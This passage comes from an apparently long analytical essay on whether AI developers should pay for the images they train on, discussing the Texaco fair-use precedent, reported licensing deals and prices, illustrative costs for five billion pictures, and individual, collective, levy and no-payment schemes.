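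Dennis Jacobs, who would write the concurrence about Warhol's originals 27 years later, dissented. He thought the photocopying market "will not crystallize unless courts reject the fair use argument". The Clearance Center's licences then covered only about 30% of journal publishers. The Center had about 500 corporate subscribers around 1990, 3,500 in 1993 after Leval's ruling, and 10,000 by 2000. This growth partly supports Jacobs, because although a trade in licences existed before the ruling, the ruling seems to have made it much bigger. Texaco settled in 1995 for a seven-figure sum and back fees.

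Newman's answer therefore only partly removes the circularity, because whether a market is "likely to be developed" depends partly on how judges are expected to rule. His answer worked in *Texaco* because he had already decided that the scientists used the copies for much the same purpose as the journals. In 2006 the same court refused to count lost fees when a publisher printed small reproductions of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band. It found that use transformative and did not think paying for other pictures proved the publisher owed money for these.

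In disputes over AI training, the two cases leave lost fees as a supporting argument. New York judges will count the fees if the owner has shown that the purposes are close, but a list of licensing deals will probably not be enough for an owner who has lost on that point. Some people would give the fees more weight. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* notes that the Copyright Office counts lost licensing opportunities among the harms from training. In the Ross appeal, according to Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had itself shown there was a market by paying a third party after Westlaw refused it a licence. Ross replied that it was the only company using headnotes in this way.

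The same reasoning gives developers a motive not to pay. In 1999 the Copyright Clearance Center was trying to sell photocopying licences to US government agencies, and the Commerce Department asked the Justice Department whether it needed one. Moss (1999), in *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"*, warned that agencies which pay for fair uses may weaken their own fair use arguments later. A developer's lawyer would give the same warning today, because a company that pays for a picture library to avoid one lawsuit may have the payment used against it in another.

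### Who sells training licences, and for how much

The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list of agreements updated in October 2026, describes the licensing market as "robust and expanding". The group's brief against OpenAI cites some of the larger deals. The New York Times licensed its journalism to Amazon in May 2025, while it was suing OpenAI. That November the major record labels signed with Klay, an AI music company. Universal and Warner each agreed to develop music tools with Stability AI, the company that Getty and the illustrators are suing over pictures. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Folha, a Brazilian newspaper, had settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

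Stability AI probably treated music and pictures differently for a practical reason. A few companies own most commercially important recordings, so a developer can clear a large catalogue through a few negotiations. No company owns a comparable share of pictures. The largest agencies hold hundreds of millions, but most photographs on the web belong to the people who took them.

The agreements also don't all cover training. Getty announced one with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, explains that it lets ChatGPT show Getty's pictures in search results but doesn't let OpenAI train on them. Getty gets a new source of income without improving a possible competitor. Getty's agreement with the search company Perplexity is similar, yet the Copyright Alliance's brief cites it in the part headed "Robust Licensing Markets for AI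 Training Exist". A display deal shows that AI companies will pay for pictures that users see, but it is weak evidence of a market for training material.

Shutterstock, the other large agency, is a better example. Gould writes that it has been especially active in seeking partnerships, with Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among others. Getty also launched its own image generator in 2023, built with Nvidia and trained only on pictures Getty had licensed. This helps owners on the question of necessity because it shows that a company can make a commercial generator without taking pictures from the web, though not that the result is as good.

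Most contracts are confidential, so few prices are public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon was paying the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Reuters published the most specific figures for pictures in April 2024. Shutterstock's first deals with large technology companies had been worth $25 million to $50 million each. Freepik, a Spanish picture site, had licensed most of its 200 million images at 2 to 4 cents each. Photobucket, an old photo-storage site, was discussing prices between 5 cents and $1 a photograph. Prices may have changed since then, but these figures suggest that developers buy pictures in bulk for cents each.

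Little of the money seems to reach individual artists. Gould concludes that the deals are mostly "at the top end of the market". She cites surveys by DACS, a British society that collects fees for visual artists, in which 96% of artists said they had not given permission for AI training. Nearly two-thirds did not know whether anyone had used their work for it. The median artist's income in 2024 was £12,500. Some artists who said they gave no permission may have agreed to an agency's terms that allow training without realizing it, so the surveys may undercount those who have signed such terms.

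Columbia Journalism Review's *Exposure to Risk* reports that freelance photographers are organising against a new Wall Street Journal contract that they say opens their work to AI training. The Journal's owner, News Corp, has licensed its journalism to OpenAI. When the Journal hired photographers to take reference pictures for its drawings, as Rick Friedman recalled, they knew what the pictures were for.

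Book authors have sometimes done better. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee, to let a technology company train AI on their work for three years, and they could refuse. A publisher can make such offers because it knows its authors and has contracts with them, but nobody has contracts with the owners of most pictures on the web.

### The cost of five billion pictures

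The sums below are illustrative and do not estimate what any company owes. Suppose a developer trains on five billion pictures, somewhat fewer than the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B, a public index of captioned images on the web.

At the $400 that Vanity Fair paid for Goldsmith's photograph in 1984, the set's 5 billion pictures would cost $2 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the fee would be roughly three times as high and the bill about $6 trillion, which no company could pay. If the developer instead divided $1 billion equally among the pictures, each would earn 20 cents. Goldsmith's 23 studio pictures of Prince would earn $4.60 in total, and a photographer with 1,000 pictures in the set would get $200.

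The $400 price is 2,000 times the 20-cent one. No agency would charge $400 a picture for billions of pictures, so totals like $2 trillion, which developers sometimes use to suggest that payment is impossible, are unrealistic. At Freepik's reported prices, the whole set would cost $100 million to $200 million, which many large developers could afford. The bigger obstacle is finding and dealing with the owners. If each negotiation took five minutes, five billion of them would take more than 200,000 years of full-time work.

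Dividing the money equally among pictures is also strange. Most pictures on the web are snapshots and product photographs, and the owner of a blurred picture of a toaster would receive as much as the owner of a studio portrait. If owners claimed only a tenth of the pictures and shared the whole pool, they would receive $2 per picture. The price would then depend more on how many owners filed claims than on what their pictures were worth to the developer.

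### Four ways to pay, or not

| Scheme | Who sets the price | Can an artist refuse? | Illustrative cost of five billion pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual licences at $400 | Artist and developer | Yes | $2 trillion |
| Collective licence with a $1 billion pool | Collecting society and developer | Usually, by staying out | 20 cents a picture |
| Levy of 3% on yearly sales of $300 million | Congress | No | $9 million a year, about a fifth of a cent a picture |
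| No payment | Nobody | No | Nothing |

When a fair use defence fails, copyright law requires individual licences. The Copyright Alliance favours this system. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025), which is about academic publishing, argues that authors should be able to refuse AI training even where the law treats it as fair use. Kochetkov cites a British consultation that drew over 11,500 responses, in which 88% of respondents wanted developers to license works in every case and 3% supported the government's plan to let owners opt out. He sees something like a public mandate in this, but people choose whether to answer a consultation, and creators had the most reason to. Gould reports that the British government has since moved away from its pro-developer position.

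The objection to individual licences is that most of the money goes to those with large collections of pictures. A developer will negotiate with Shutterstock but not with a wedding photographer. Artists with few pictures would keep the right to refuse, which some value more than the money, but they would rarely receive an offer.

Under a collective licence, a society sells one permission for all its members' works and divides the fee among them, as ASCAP does for songwriters. Gould wants societies such as DACS to sell blanket licences for training. The Copyright Office recommended leaving the licensing market to develop "without government intervention", though it recognised the logistical and financial hurdles, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*. If the market fails in some field, the Office would consider extended collective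 licensing, according to AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policies. Under that system, which Nordic countries have used for decades, the society can also license the works of people who never joined, unless they opt out.

Collective licensing worked for Texaco's photocopies because journal articles carry the publisher's name and companies could report what they copied. Pictures on the web often carry no name. If a society spent 10 cents tracing the owner of each picture, it would use up half of the $1 billion pool. Voluntary licensing also depends on developers' fear of losing in court. If judges hold that training is fair use, developers will have much less reason to buy a blanket licence.

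A levy would not have that weakness, because Congress could impose it whether or not training is fair use. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, proposed one in 2023 that would charge companies offering generative AI for output that can replace human work. Collecting societies would spend the money on human artists, and nobody would need to prove which pictures a model had learned from. Congress created a similar levy in 1992, a 3% charge on blank digital audio media, and shared the money among musicians and record companies. The table applies that rate to the $300 million that the film studios said Midjourney earned in 2024.

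Artists could not refuse the use of their work under a levy, and $9 million a year from one company, spread over five billion pictures, would come to less than a fifth of a cent each. Congress would also have to choose a rate while AI companies and copyright owners lobbied hard. A company that had paid for all its training pictures might reasonably object to paying twice. The Copyright Office opposes compulsory licensing, and a levy would have much the same effect on owners. Still, a levy is the scheme closest to what Ochoa wanted for Goldsmith, a reasonable fee without a right to stop the use.

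Most AI developers argue that they owe nothing, and the work of Lemley, Casey and Sag supports them. A duty to pay could also leave a few firms in control of the best models, because a company with billions of dollars can buy licences from Getty, the record labels and the newspapers, while a university laboratory cannot. The main objection to unpaid use is market dilution, which Chhabria described for books. Lee and colleagues describe the courts' options as ranging from no liability to shutting generative AI down. Courts can avoid both extremes more easily if they decide product by product.

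### Is training like an artist's reference?

A licence to train AI on a photograph resembles an artist reference licence in several ways. In both cases the buyer wants the photograph as a source and doesn't plan to print it. The fee covers access and permission to copy, without making everything the buyer produces a derivative work. The buyer may then compete with the photographer for the same magazine page. Many artists now do not know whether anyone has trained on their work, just as Goldsmith did not know about the 1984 deal.

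The comparison between licensing a reference photograph and licensing training material fails mainly because of scale. Vanity Fair licensed one picture for one illustration in one issue, and Warhol's portrait plainly came from it. An AI developer who licenses a picture gets a small part of the material for a product that can make unlimited images, and usually no one can tell which photographs contributed to any of them. The terms of the 1984 invoice would make little sense in a training contract, since nobody can credit five billion sources under an image. An illustrator without a reference also has nothing to draw from, while removing one picture from a training set would barely change the model. $400 can therefore be a fair price for a reference but far too high for one training example.

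The comparison works much better for fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set. Lee and colleagues treat this as a separate stage, and a different company often does it. Suppose a company fine-tunes an image generator on 200 portraits by one photographer, to sell magazines new portraits that look like hers. It chose her pictures for their particular qualities, it wants her customers, and it can easily find her. At Goldsmith's 1984 price, the licence would cost $80,000, a sum the two could negotiate. Copyright would not protect her style, but the company would still have copied 200 of her photographs for a purpose very close to her own, and it would have trouble explaining why it had not asked her for a licence.
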